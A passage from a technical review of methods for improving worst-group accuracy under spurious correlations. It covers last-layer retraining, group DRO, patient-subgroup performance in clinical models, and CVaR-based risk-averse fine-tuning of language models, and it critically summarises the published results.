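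Another problem with convergent validity is that it measures a benchmark's agreement with about ten others, and no independent standard shows which of them are right. Citybirds also probably raises Waterbirds's score, because it is a near copy with the same K and is likely to rank methods similarly.

The choice of benchmarks affects which method performs best. With group labels available, group DRO has the highest average over all the benchmarks, but resampling has the highest average over those that pass the tests. Group DRO was the best method on two of the three benchmarks that fail, so removing them was bound to hurt its standing. The difference is small, with resampling averaging 72.4% and group DRO 71.6% on the nine datasets for which Bell and colleagues compare the two choices.

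Bell and colleagues also suggest that engineers compute K for their own data and use whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest K. So far, this has shown no clear advantage over always resampling. It gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, but it did nearly 8 points worse than resampling on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. It averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for always resampling.

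### When the rare group itself changes

All of these benchmarks assume that members of a rare group look much the same in training and testing, and that only the group's share changes. This is a strong assumption for a group with 56 training images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) changed the rare groups in three datasets to see what happens when the assumption fails.

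In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training but wore glasses in testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In a set of colored digits, the rare group's test images were rotated by 90 degrees. The other groups in each dataset stayed the same. Every method in the table used group labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent, first on the usual data and then on the changed data.

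| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 / 59.8 | 90.6 / 91.7 | 73.1 / 65.9 |
| LISA | 89.3 / 60.6 | 89.2 / 79.1 | 73.3 / 42.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7 / 50.3 | 90.2 / 89.2 | 59.8 / 28.0 |
| PDE | 91.0 / 56.3 | 90.3 / 84.4 | 72.6 / 65.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4 / 72.1 | 90.8 / 93.7 | 73.6 / 71.8 |

LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples, and PDE starts with a small group-balanced set and adds the remaining data in stages. On CelebA, all four existing methods lost about 30 points or more, which erased most of their advantage over the 47.7% that average-loss training had scored on the usual data. Jo and colleagues didn't run average-loss training or JTT on the changed data, so it is unclear how much advantage the methods would keep in a direct comparison.

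Average accuracy did not reveal the problem. For group DRO on CelebA, it fell only from 92.6% to 92.4% after the change. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal such a failure either if none of the blond men in the validation set wore glasses.

The change to Waterbirds lowered Group DRO's score by 2.4 points, from 94.1% on the original data with corrected labels. The score appears to rise if the original labels are kept, which Jo and colleagues trace to mislabeled birds.

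Their own method combines group DRO with small changes to the network's features. For each training example, it shifts the features in a direction that raises the loss, and then trains the model to give the correct label anyway. The largest allowed shift for group g is

ε_g = ε / √n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and ε is a constant. On Waterbirds, this allows a shift about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues used the same dependence on group size when they added C/√n_g to each group's loss, but their term doesn't create any new variation among the examples.

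The method helped most on CelebA, where it beat the next best method by more than 11 points, but it still scored 18 points lower than it did with the usual data. Shifting features can make a classifier less sensitive to small differences, but the shifted features won't reliably match those of unfamiliar members of the group.

A similar change happens without any rearrangement in the satellite images in *WILDS*, where the task is to identify how people use a piece of land. The models trained on images from before 2013. On new images from the same period, average-loss training was 69.1% accurate for Africa, among the best results for any region. On images from 2016 onward, accuracy there fell to 32.3%, the worst of any region. Group DRO, with years as the groups, did no better, at 30.8%. When Koh and colleagues replaced half of the training images with more recent ones, keeping the total the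 same, average-loss training reached 48.6% on the worst region.

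## Retraining only the last layer on balanced data

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, balancing the data only when training a network's last layer gave a higher average worst-group accuracy than class resampling, JTT or CVaR. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used a version with group labels and got results close to those of group DRO. They argue that a network trained on average loss already learns the features a rare group needs, but its last layer puts too much weight on the shortcut.

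### Refitting the classifier

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer combines them into a score for each class. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With two classes, the last layer is a logistic regression on the feature vector z:

P(waterbird | z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

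1. Train the whole network on the average loss, with no balancing and no early stopping.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels and balance it by group subsampling.
3. Fit a new w and b to this balanced set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights. Each fit includes an L1 penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The penalty matters a lot on Waterbirds because the balanced set has only about 500 images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The penalty's strength is the only hyperparameter they tune in the refit.

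The held-out data came from each dataset's standard validation set. CelebA's has 182 blond men, so a balanced subset contains 728 photographs. Someone has to label more than 728, though, to find those men among the set's 19,867 photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Average loss | After the refit | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
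| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments (sixteen groups) | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

Both stages of DFR minimize an average loss rather than a tail objective, and the second stage gives every group equal weight in that average. DFR needs no group labels in the training set, but it fits the classifier to validation data that group DRO and JTT use only for tuning. This is a particular advantage on Waterbirds, whose validation set is unusually balanced. Kirichenko and colleagues defend this by arguing that anyone who has group labels for the validation data should use them to improve the model as well as to tune it.

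### What the network had already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether the features were good enough before the refit. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on the same birds against a plain gray background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, gray background |
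|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on birds against gray reached 95.5%. So even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds could recognize the birds almost as well once the background was removed.

They also found that the network's score for a photograph is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a waterbird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a land background subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network gives the correct label a probability of only 27%. In a balanced set the background doesn't predict the label, so refitting the last layer shrinks the background's contribution. If that contribution falls to zero, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%.

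But training on Waterbirds may not have produced these features. All the networks in the table started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Refitting the last layer of an ImageNet network, without first training the network on Waterbirds, gave 88.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, the refit reached only 53.9%. CelebA, with 34 times as many training images, is better evidence for their claim. A network trained from scratch on CelebA went from 39.8% to 85.0% after the refit, while the ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%.

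The features also get worse as the shortcut becomes more reliable. On colored digits, a refit raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when 95% of the training digits had their class's usual color. When all of them did, the refit raised it from 0% to 77.3%. In a harder test, each image paired an easy digit with a picture of a car or truck, and the task was to identify the vehicle. When the digit always predicted the vehicle in training, a refit did about as poorly as the 61.4% achieved by refitting a network trained on the digits alone. When 1% of the training images were exceptions, the refit came close to the best achievable accuracy.

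### Why the refit needs new examples

Refitting on a balanced subset of the training data works less well than refitting on the validation data. On CelebA it gave 80.7%, compared with 88.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the network's features for blond men it has trained on differ from those for new ones, so a classifier fitted to the training examples doesn't transfer well.

They tested this by removing all the blond men from the first stage and using them only in the refit. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%, even though the network had learned its features without them. On CivilComments, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 58.0% to 66.5%. On Waterbirds, the change made no real difference.

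Nguyen and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time, found an even larger effect on CelebA. Their refit reached 69.2% when it reused the first stage's data and 90.6% when they held back 30% of the training set for it.

### Group DRO on the last layer

Nguyen and colleagues refit the last layer with group DRO, so their method includes a worst-group objective. They compared it with fixed balancing on the same features, again holding back 30% of the training data. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent.

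| Refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | 87.1 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 56.4 |
| Group subsampling | 81.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 69.1 |

This probably overstates the advantage of group DRO. Thirty percent of the Waterbirds training set contains about 17 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset has only about 68 images. DFR also uses subsampling, but it averages ten fits with a tuned L1 penalty, and it got 74.7% on MultiNLI, far above the 64.0% here. When Nguyen and colleagues used validation data for the refit, as DFR does, group DRO reached 90.9%, 88.5%, 77.4% and 70.3% on the four datasets. Group DRO was clearly better than DFR only on MultiNLI, where it also beat balancing for whole networks.

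With the same held-back data, group DRO reached 90.4% on CelebA when used to train only the last layer, but 78.3% when used to train every layer. This fits the earlier finding that group DRO fails when a model can fit all its training examples, since a single layer has much less capacity to do so.

### Two explanations for an unexpected gain

LaBonte and colleagues found in 2023 that last-layer retraining could help a great deal with group labels used only for model selection. It seemed to work even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set, which was hard to explain if the benefit came from balance. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested two possible explanations.

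Their initial hypothesis was based on neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class tend to converge to the class average during long training runs. Common groups dominate that average, so the classifier would be biased. Held-out examples don't collapse this way, and refitting the last layer on them might make it approach the max-margin classifier, which can be fairer to rare groups.

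The experiments didn't support this. Hill and colleagues measured how much features varied within classes relative to how much they varied between classes. This ratio goes to zero under neural collapse, but it stayed well above zero on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. The refitted layer had not converged to the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

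The other hypothesis was that the held-out data had been better balanced. Hill and colleagues varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of that of the common ones, separately in the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data constant. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on both sets together. Refitting the last layer helped significantly only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced.

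The worst-group accuracy of the refitted models also tended to rise and fall with that of the ordinary models. The average correlation was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA. Each coefficient appears to be based on only five ratios, and one of the coefficients for CelebA was just 0.35. The direct comparison of more and less balanced sets is stronger evidence.

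When the data kept its natural proportions and no balancing was applied, refitting the last layer never clearly beat average-loss training. Hill and colleagues therefore attribute the 2023 gains to details of the setup. On CelebA and CivilComments, the original networks were trained with class upsampling, which can collapse in long runs, so the baseline was weak. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, which is more balanced than the training set. An earlier workshop paper by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness without Group Annotations*, had noted that class balancing alone explained some of the gains.

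Balance can also come from weights based on a first model's mistakes. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, refit the last layer with the weights

wᵢ ∝ e^(−γpᵢ) / n(yᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the first model gives the correct label and n(yᵢ) is the size of the example's class. At γ = 0 this is class balancing. At γ = 5, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 70 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.95. The weights favor high-loss examples, as in CVaR, but they stay fixed during the refit, as in JTT.

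### How much the balancing method matters

How the held-out set is balanced can change the result a lot. On CelebA, subsampling groups when retraining the last layer consistently beat both upsampling and upweighting them, regardless of how Hill and colleagues had balanced the classes in the first stage.

The first stage of training matters less because refitting the last layer can repair some of the damage from that stage. Training the whole network with class upweighting gave very poor worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but a class-balanced refit brought it within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network. Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse to training all the layers with these weights, and say that a linear classifier on fixed features doesn't have this instability. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, no refit without group labels beat average-loss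 training.

### When the features are the problem

Retraining the last layer can only change how the network uses the features it already has. That fits Yang and colleagues' finding that balancing the data for the classifier alone helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with attribute imbalance or unseen attributes.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with ImageNet networks, which tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

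### Whether groups should be equal in size

DFR weights every group equally, but Hill and colleagues' results on MultiNLI showed that this isn't always best. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which other proportions work.

They start with a simplified model in which the label and the attribute each determine one part of the features, with normally distributed noise. Let m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly the features separate the two labels and the two attribute values. A linear classifier gives the attribute part a relative weight of τ and adds an offset b. Its accuracy on a group is

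Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂ ± b) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first sign is plus if the attribute matches the label, and the second is plus for the positive class. With four equal groups, the best classifier has τ = 0 and b = 0, so its accuracy is Φ(√m₁) on every group, or 92.1% for m₁ = 2.

Some unequal group proportions lead to exactly the same classifier as equal ones. The attribute is useless for predicting the label whenever each of its values makes up the same share of both classes, even if one value is rare. Groups of 45%, 5%, 45% and 5% therefore work as well as four groups of 25%, if there is enough data. This may be why balancing the classifier had no effect under attribute imbalance in Yang and colleagues' tests.

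One of Pan and colleagues' experiments illustrates the benefit. They started with 9,000 images in the style of Waterbirds, with only 28 in the smallest group. Oversampling every group to the same size gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, while oversampling to the proportions that their method recommends gave 54.1%. Those proportions made the classes nearly equal but left the same background in 87% of one class and 89% of the other. Each image in the smallest group then appeared about 31 times instead of 229, which leaves less opportunity for memorization. (They report an improvement for undersampling too, but their baseline figures can't be right, since the average over groups is lower than the worst group.)

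Pan and colleagues also trained networks on 343 different mixtures of the groups. On the Waterbirds-style images, accuracy averaged over the groups was 95.3% with equal groups and 95.9% to 96.6% with the best tenth of the mixtures. Picking the best of so many runs favors lucky ones, although the top mixtures still averaged 95.4% to 96.5% over three runs. These results are stronger evidence that many mixtures work about as well as equal groups than that any mixture works better.

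Pan and colleagues tested four methods that retrain the last layer, including DFR. They made the group proportions in the held-out set unequal while keeping its size the same. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about the same or improved.

Engineers who can still collect data can use the model's derivatives to decide which groups to add to first. Pan and colleagues compared this rule with moving straight toward equal groups, starting from three very imbalanced mixtures on each of four datasets. After 15 steps, their rule had higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 cases. In one test on CelebA, it reached 80.2%, compared with 69.3% for moving straight toward equal groups. They chose starting points where the theory predicted a large difference, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

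## Patient subgroups in clinical prediction

Hospitals use models to estimate which patients are likely to die or be readmitted and to detect disease in scans, so a model that performs poorly on one group of patients can harm that group. In two large comparisons, one on hospital records and one on medical images, specialized methods rarely beat average-loss training on the patient groups where models performed worst. Part of the reason may be that outcomes are harder to predict for some groups, and reweighting the data cannot change that.

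Groups in Waterbirds and CelebA combine an attribute with a label. In most medical studies, a group is everyone who shares a demographic attribute, such as all patients aged 75 or older, so it contains both people who had the outcome and people who didn't. Yang and colleagues point out that maximizing performance on the worst such group is what fairness researchers call minimax fairness. Giving every group equal weight doesn't change the share of patients with the outcome in any group, so it leaves any correlation between the attribute and the outcome in place. That correlation may not be spurious. Older patients are more likely to die in the hospital, and a good model should use that fact.

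### Hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used three databases of US hospital records.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes to predict |
|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford hospitals) | 212,140 | Death in the hospital, stay of seven days or more, readmission within 30 days |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care, one hospital) | 21,139 | Death in the hospital |
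| eICU (intensive care, many hospitals) | 30,680 | Death in the hospital |

They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex, or by age, one attribute at a time. The baseline was training to minimize average loss over all patients. They compared it with training a separate model for each group, sampling equally from each group, choosing models by the worst group's loss or AUC, and using five versions of group DRO.

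One of these versions addresses a problem that standard group DRO has with outcomes of different frequency. In STARR, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in the hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. If a model only knew a group's death rate p and gave everyone in the group that risk, its loss would be

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0.170 for the older group and 0.037 for the younger one. Standard group DRO therefore tends to put its weight on the oldest patients even if the model already predicts their outcomes as well as anyone could. The modified version subtracts this quantity from each group's loss before comparing the groups.

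For predicting deaths in the STARR data, none of the alternatives to average-loss training significantly raised the worst group's AUC. A few improved calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. Drawing equally from each racial group reduced the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 percentage points to 0.30. Separate models reduced it from 0.63 to 0.33 for patients under 30, which matters because only 0.69% of them die. Group DRO reduced it from 0.68 to 0.31 for the oldest patients. But with 13 groups, three measures and many methods, chance alone would produce a few such results.

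Group DRO over age groups also made predictions somewhat worse, raising the loss and lowering the AUC, particularly for younger patients. The decline was largest for the version that set its weights by AUC and smallest for the version that corrected for death rates.

The alternatives did little better on the other four tasks. Some improved overall calibration for long stays but did not lower the loss. None helped with readmission, and in both intensive-care databases average-loss training was best overall and for every group.

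The design may have put group DRO at a disadvantage. Pfohl and colleagues tuned its step size and stopping rule but reused the learning rate, network size and dropout they had chosen for average-loss training. The imbalance was also mild. Even the smallest group in STARR, Black patients, had 8,189 people, or 3.9% of the total. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods might help more with smaller datasets or extreme imbalance.

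### Neglected groups and harder groups

The STARR age groups show why giving a group more weight may not help. The death counts below are each group's size multiplied by its death rate, and the AUCs are for models trained on average loss.

| Age | Patients | Deaths (approx.) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 289 | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 516 | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 947 | 0.82 |
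| 65–74 | 38,555 | 1,122 | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 35,206 | 1,436 | 0.73 |

The oldest group has five times as many deaths to learn from as the group aged 30 to 44, yet its AUC is 16 points lower, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason. A shortage is a more plausible explanation for the youngest group's AUC, although that AUC is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.80). AUC also depends on how much risk varies within a group, so we can't tell from these figures alone how good each group's predictions could be.

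Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, separate the two explanations by splitting a group's expected squared error into three parts:

expected error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is how far the model's average prediction, over many possible training sets, is from the best possible prediction. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error remains even with unlimited data and an ideal model, because the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. If training neglects a group, the model's bias or variance on that group is high, and giving the group more weight or adding more patients from it can help. An intrinsically harder group has high irreducible error, which only more informative inputs can reduce.

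Worst-group training can go wrong when the second kind of error dominates. Suppose a blood test divides one group evenly into patients with a 10% risk and patients with a 90% risk, but doesn't help predict risk in a second group, where everyone's risk is 50%. The lowest possible mean squared error is 0.09 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. A model that ignores the test and predicts a 50% risk for everyone already achieves the lowest possible worst-group error, 0.25. Using the test would greatly improve predictions for the first group, but it wouldn't reduce the worst-group error, which is what the training minimizes.

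In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of group one has. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study of chest X-rays in which models did better on women when trained only on women. But for some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, even those models did worse on women than on men. Breast tissue can obscure part of the image, which might make the task intrinsically harder. However, *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) cites later experimental work that attributes the differences between the sexes to peculiarities of the datasets rather than anatomy.

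Wrong labels can also make a group look harder than it is. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that an automatic labeler had marked as showing no disease. The labeler was right about only 64.1% of them. Its accuracy was lowest for patients over 80, the age group on which the classifiers also did worst. If such errors are random, a model may be better than its test score suggests, since the test labels contain them too.

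The choice of performance measure also affects which group looks worst. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) searched for patient subgroups on which clinical risk models did unusually well or badly, and found different subgroups with different measures.

### Medical images

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 methods, including average-loss training, group balancing and group DRO, on ten datasets, training over 7,000 models. The datasets ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays, and also included skin photographs, eye images, and CT scans of the heart and lungs. It grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time.

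Zong and colleagues ranked the methods for each combination of dataset and attribute. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain, and then a Nemenyi test to compare pairs of methods. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps, ranked first for worst-group and overall AUC, but neither it nor any other method was significantly better than average-loss training on those measures or on the gap between groups. No method was significantly better on images from other hospitals or scanners either.

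With 11 methods and about 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, two average ranks must be more than three places apart for the test to count the difference as significant. A method that ranked exactly one place above average-loss training every time would not pass. The results therefore show no sign of a large, consistent advantage, but they don't rule out a small one.

Model selection made a clearer difference. Zong and colleagues excluded any model if another did better for one group without doing worse for any other, then picked the remaining model with the highest worst-group AUC. For models trained to minimize average loss, this gave significantly better worst-group results than choosing by overall AUC, with no significant loss in overall AUC. Pfohl and colleagues used hospital records and found no such gain for the worst group, so the benefit may depend on the data.

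Other imaging studies have mostly had similar results. On two large chest X-ray collections, Zhang and colleagues found that group DRO, JTT and ARL were no better than group balancing for the worst group, and JTT and ARL seemed to give worse-calibrated models. Group balancing beat plain average-loss training in some cases. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies for 15 findings and found no significant difference among the strategies in how much AUC varied between groups.

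### Closing the gap by making predictions worse

Many fairness methods try to equalize performance across groups, which is a different goal from improving performance on the worst group. If two groups have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75, a model that scores 0.74 on both closes the gap by doing worse on each group, while a model that scores 0.90 and 0.78 improves on both but widens the gap. Zong and colleagues suggest that the gap matters more when patients compete for scarce resources such as intensive-care beds, and that the worst group's performance matters more in diagnosis.

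Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of harm. They trained X-ray classifiers with a penalty for scoring patients with the same diagnosis differently across racial and ethnic groups. As they strengthened the penalty, the differences in error rates went to zero, but AUC fell sharply. No group improved on any measure of overall performance, and whenever the model detected a larger share of cases, it also produced more false alarms.

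In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared each method with carefully tuned average-loss training on seven image datasets, including two of skin conditions. They counted how often each method helped or harmed the groups. The table shows the number of datasets with each result on test data.

| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-off group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-off group better |
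|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image changes (RandAugment) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty on the gap (GapReg) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Group DRO made both groups worse on five datasets, though mostly by less than a point. It raised the worst group's AUC from 88.4% to 90.1% on one skin dataset and lowered it from 84.7% to 84.0% on the other. Last-layer retraining had looked better for both groups on all seven validation sets, perhaps because it fits the classifier to validation data. Tan and colleagues note that improving both groups was easier on Waterbirds than on datasets with demographic groups, so Waterbirds results may overstate how useful the methods are.

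A dialysis study shows that new information can do more than a fairness method. *Intra-Session recurrence in intradialytic hypotension prediction* is about predicting dangerous drops in blood pressure during treatment, and it compares patients whose blood pressure was normally higher with those whose was normally lower.

| Model | AUC, higher pressure | AUC, lower pressure | AUC, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
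| Baseline | 0.754 | 0.843 | 0.824 |
| With adversarial training | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.787 |
| With information about drops | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.879 |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap, partly by making predictions worse for the better-off group. Adding information about whether drops had occurred improved predictions for both groups. But when the researchers defined a drop by how far the pressure fell instead of how low it got, the same information widened the gap while improving overall performance. Pfohl and colleagues likewise recommend collecting more data from poorly served groups, or measuring additional features that make their outcomes easier to predict.

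### Where balancing helped

The strongest recent result in favor of balancing comes from a case where the training data clearly underrepresented one group. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline parts of the heart in MRI scans, deliberately using data from 4,221 White people and only 15 Black people. The table gives the median overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match.

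| Training method | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling Black people | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Weighting their loss more heavily | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Standard training on images cropped to the heart | 0.959 | 0.937 |

Oversampling removed nearly all of the gap with almost no loss of performance for White people, even though each Black person appeared about 281 times as often as each White person. Weighting the loss did worse than no correction, although it is equivalent to oversampling in expectation. This may be because most batches contained no Black people, so training alternated between many tiny updates and a few very large ones. Group DRO helped less than oversampling, but Lee and colleagues used a different loss function for it, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

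The benefit of oversampling did not carry over to 84 patients at a London hospital. The standard model's scores there already showed no significant gap between White patients (0.886) and Black patients (0.879). Oversampling barely changed the score for White patients and lowered the score for Black patients to 0.872.

Cropping the images to the heart was more reliable. Lee and colleagues had earlier found that image differences outside the heart contributed to the gap, so they trained one network to locate the heart and a second to outline it in the cropped image. Cropping combined with oversampling raised the London scores to 0.928 for White patients and 0.920 for Black patients.

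## Tail objectives for rare harmful outputs of language models

In the experiments so far, a rare failure has meant a failure on a rare kind of input, such as a blond man or a waterbird on land. A language model can also fail rarely on a single input, because it samples its answers at random. The same question might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. At that rate, a model that answers a billion questions a day would give 100,000 harmful answers.

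Earlier work applied CVaR to training examples. Researchers have since tried applying it to a model's outputs to reduce rare harmful ones. They report better scores on the worst outputs, but they typically trained on the worst 10% to 40% of responses. Much rarer outputs are hard to reduce mainly because training almost never samples them.

### The worst responses to each prompt

Companies commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before training, and r(x, y) is the reward, each response's penalized reward is

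G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Standard RLHF maximizes the average of G over all prompts and responses. The risk-averse version maximizes

average over prompts x of [ CVaR(α) of G(x, y) over the model's responses y ]

Higher rewards are better, so CVaR here is the mean of the lowest fraction α of rewards. Some objectives combine CVaR with the average reward. For example, *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) uses a weighted sum of the two for image generators.

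The threshold form of CVaR also applies here, with the signs reversed. If η is the score that a fraction α of responses fall below, training in effect replaces each response's score G with η − (1/α) · max(η − G, 0). With α = 0.1 and η = 2, responses that score 3 and 5 both count as 2, so making a good answer better doesn't improve the objective. A response that scores 1 counts as −8, and one that scores −1 counts as −28.

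The result depends on what training ranks. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary, and the model answers them well 99% of the time (a score of 1) and harmfully 1% of the time (−10). The other 5% are hard prompts, and every answer to them is poor (−2). The table shows where the training weight goes at α = 5%.

| What training ranks | Harmful answers | Poor answers to hard prompts | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
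| Nothing (average reward) | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Prompts, by average score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All responses together | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| Responses to each prompt separately | 19% | 5% | 76% |

A tail objective over prompts misses the harmful answers completely, because the prompts that produce them have a good average across all their answers. A tail objective over groups of users also misses them if every group gets harmful answers equally often, because moving weight from one group to another then doesn't put more weight on those answers.

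### Fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) brought CVaR into RLHF. The method generates one response to each prompt in a batch and updates the model only on the responses with the lowest rewards. The selected responses probably come mostly from hard prompts, because responses to different prompts are ranked together and a prompt such as the opening of an angry review tends to get an angry continuation.

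Training on failures alone would give the model few successes to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already fine-tuned on positive text, train on the whole batch for the first updates, and then steadily reduce the share of the batch they use to α.

They tested this on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one task, the model had to complete movie reviews in a positive tone. In two others, it had to continue online text without toxicity, using prompts from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts collections. The table gives the average score of responses to the worst prompts, with the standard deviation over three runs. Scores are on the scoring models' own scales, not percentages, and higher is better.

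| Task | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, GPT-2 | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw, GPT-2 | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Positive reviews, GPT-J (one run) | −2.47 | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The risk-averse models did better every time. The gap on the GPT-2 reviews was only about two standard errors, but the gaps on the toxicity tasks were five or more.

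These results are about hard prompts, though. Chaudhary and colleagues averaged the scores of responses to the lowest-scoring prompts, but a model can average well on those prompts and still occasionally give a terrible answer to any of them.

The risk-averse models also had higher average rewards over all prompts, which is surprising because the method stops training on its best responses. One possible explanation is that they moved further from their starting point, π₀. The method adjusts the penalty β automatically during training, using only the selected responses, which may have let the risk-averse models move further than the standard ones. Consistent with this, risk-averse GPT-2 had a perplexity of 47.4, compared with 44.3 for standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, here positive reviews. Standard RLHF with a weaker penalty might have narrowed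 the gap in reward.

### One model for several risk levels

Choosing α is difficult, and changing it normally means training another model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input. An operator could then set a low α for medical advice and a higher one for creative writing.

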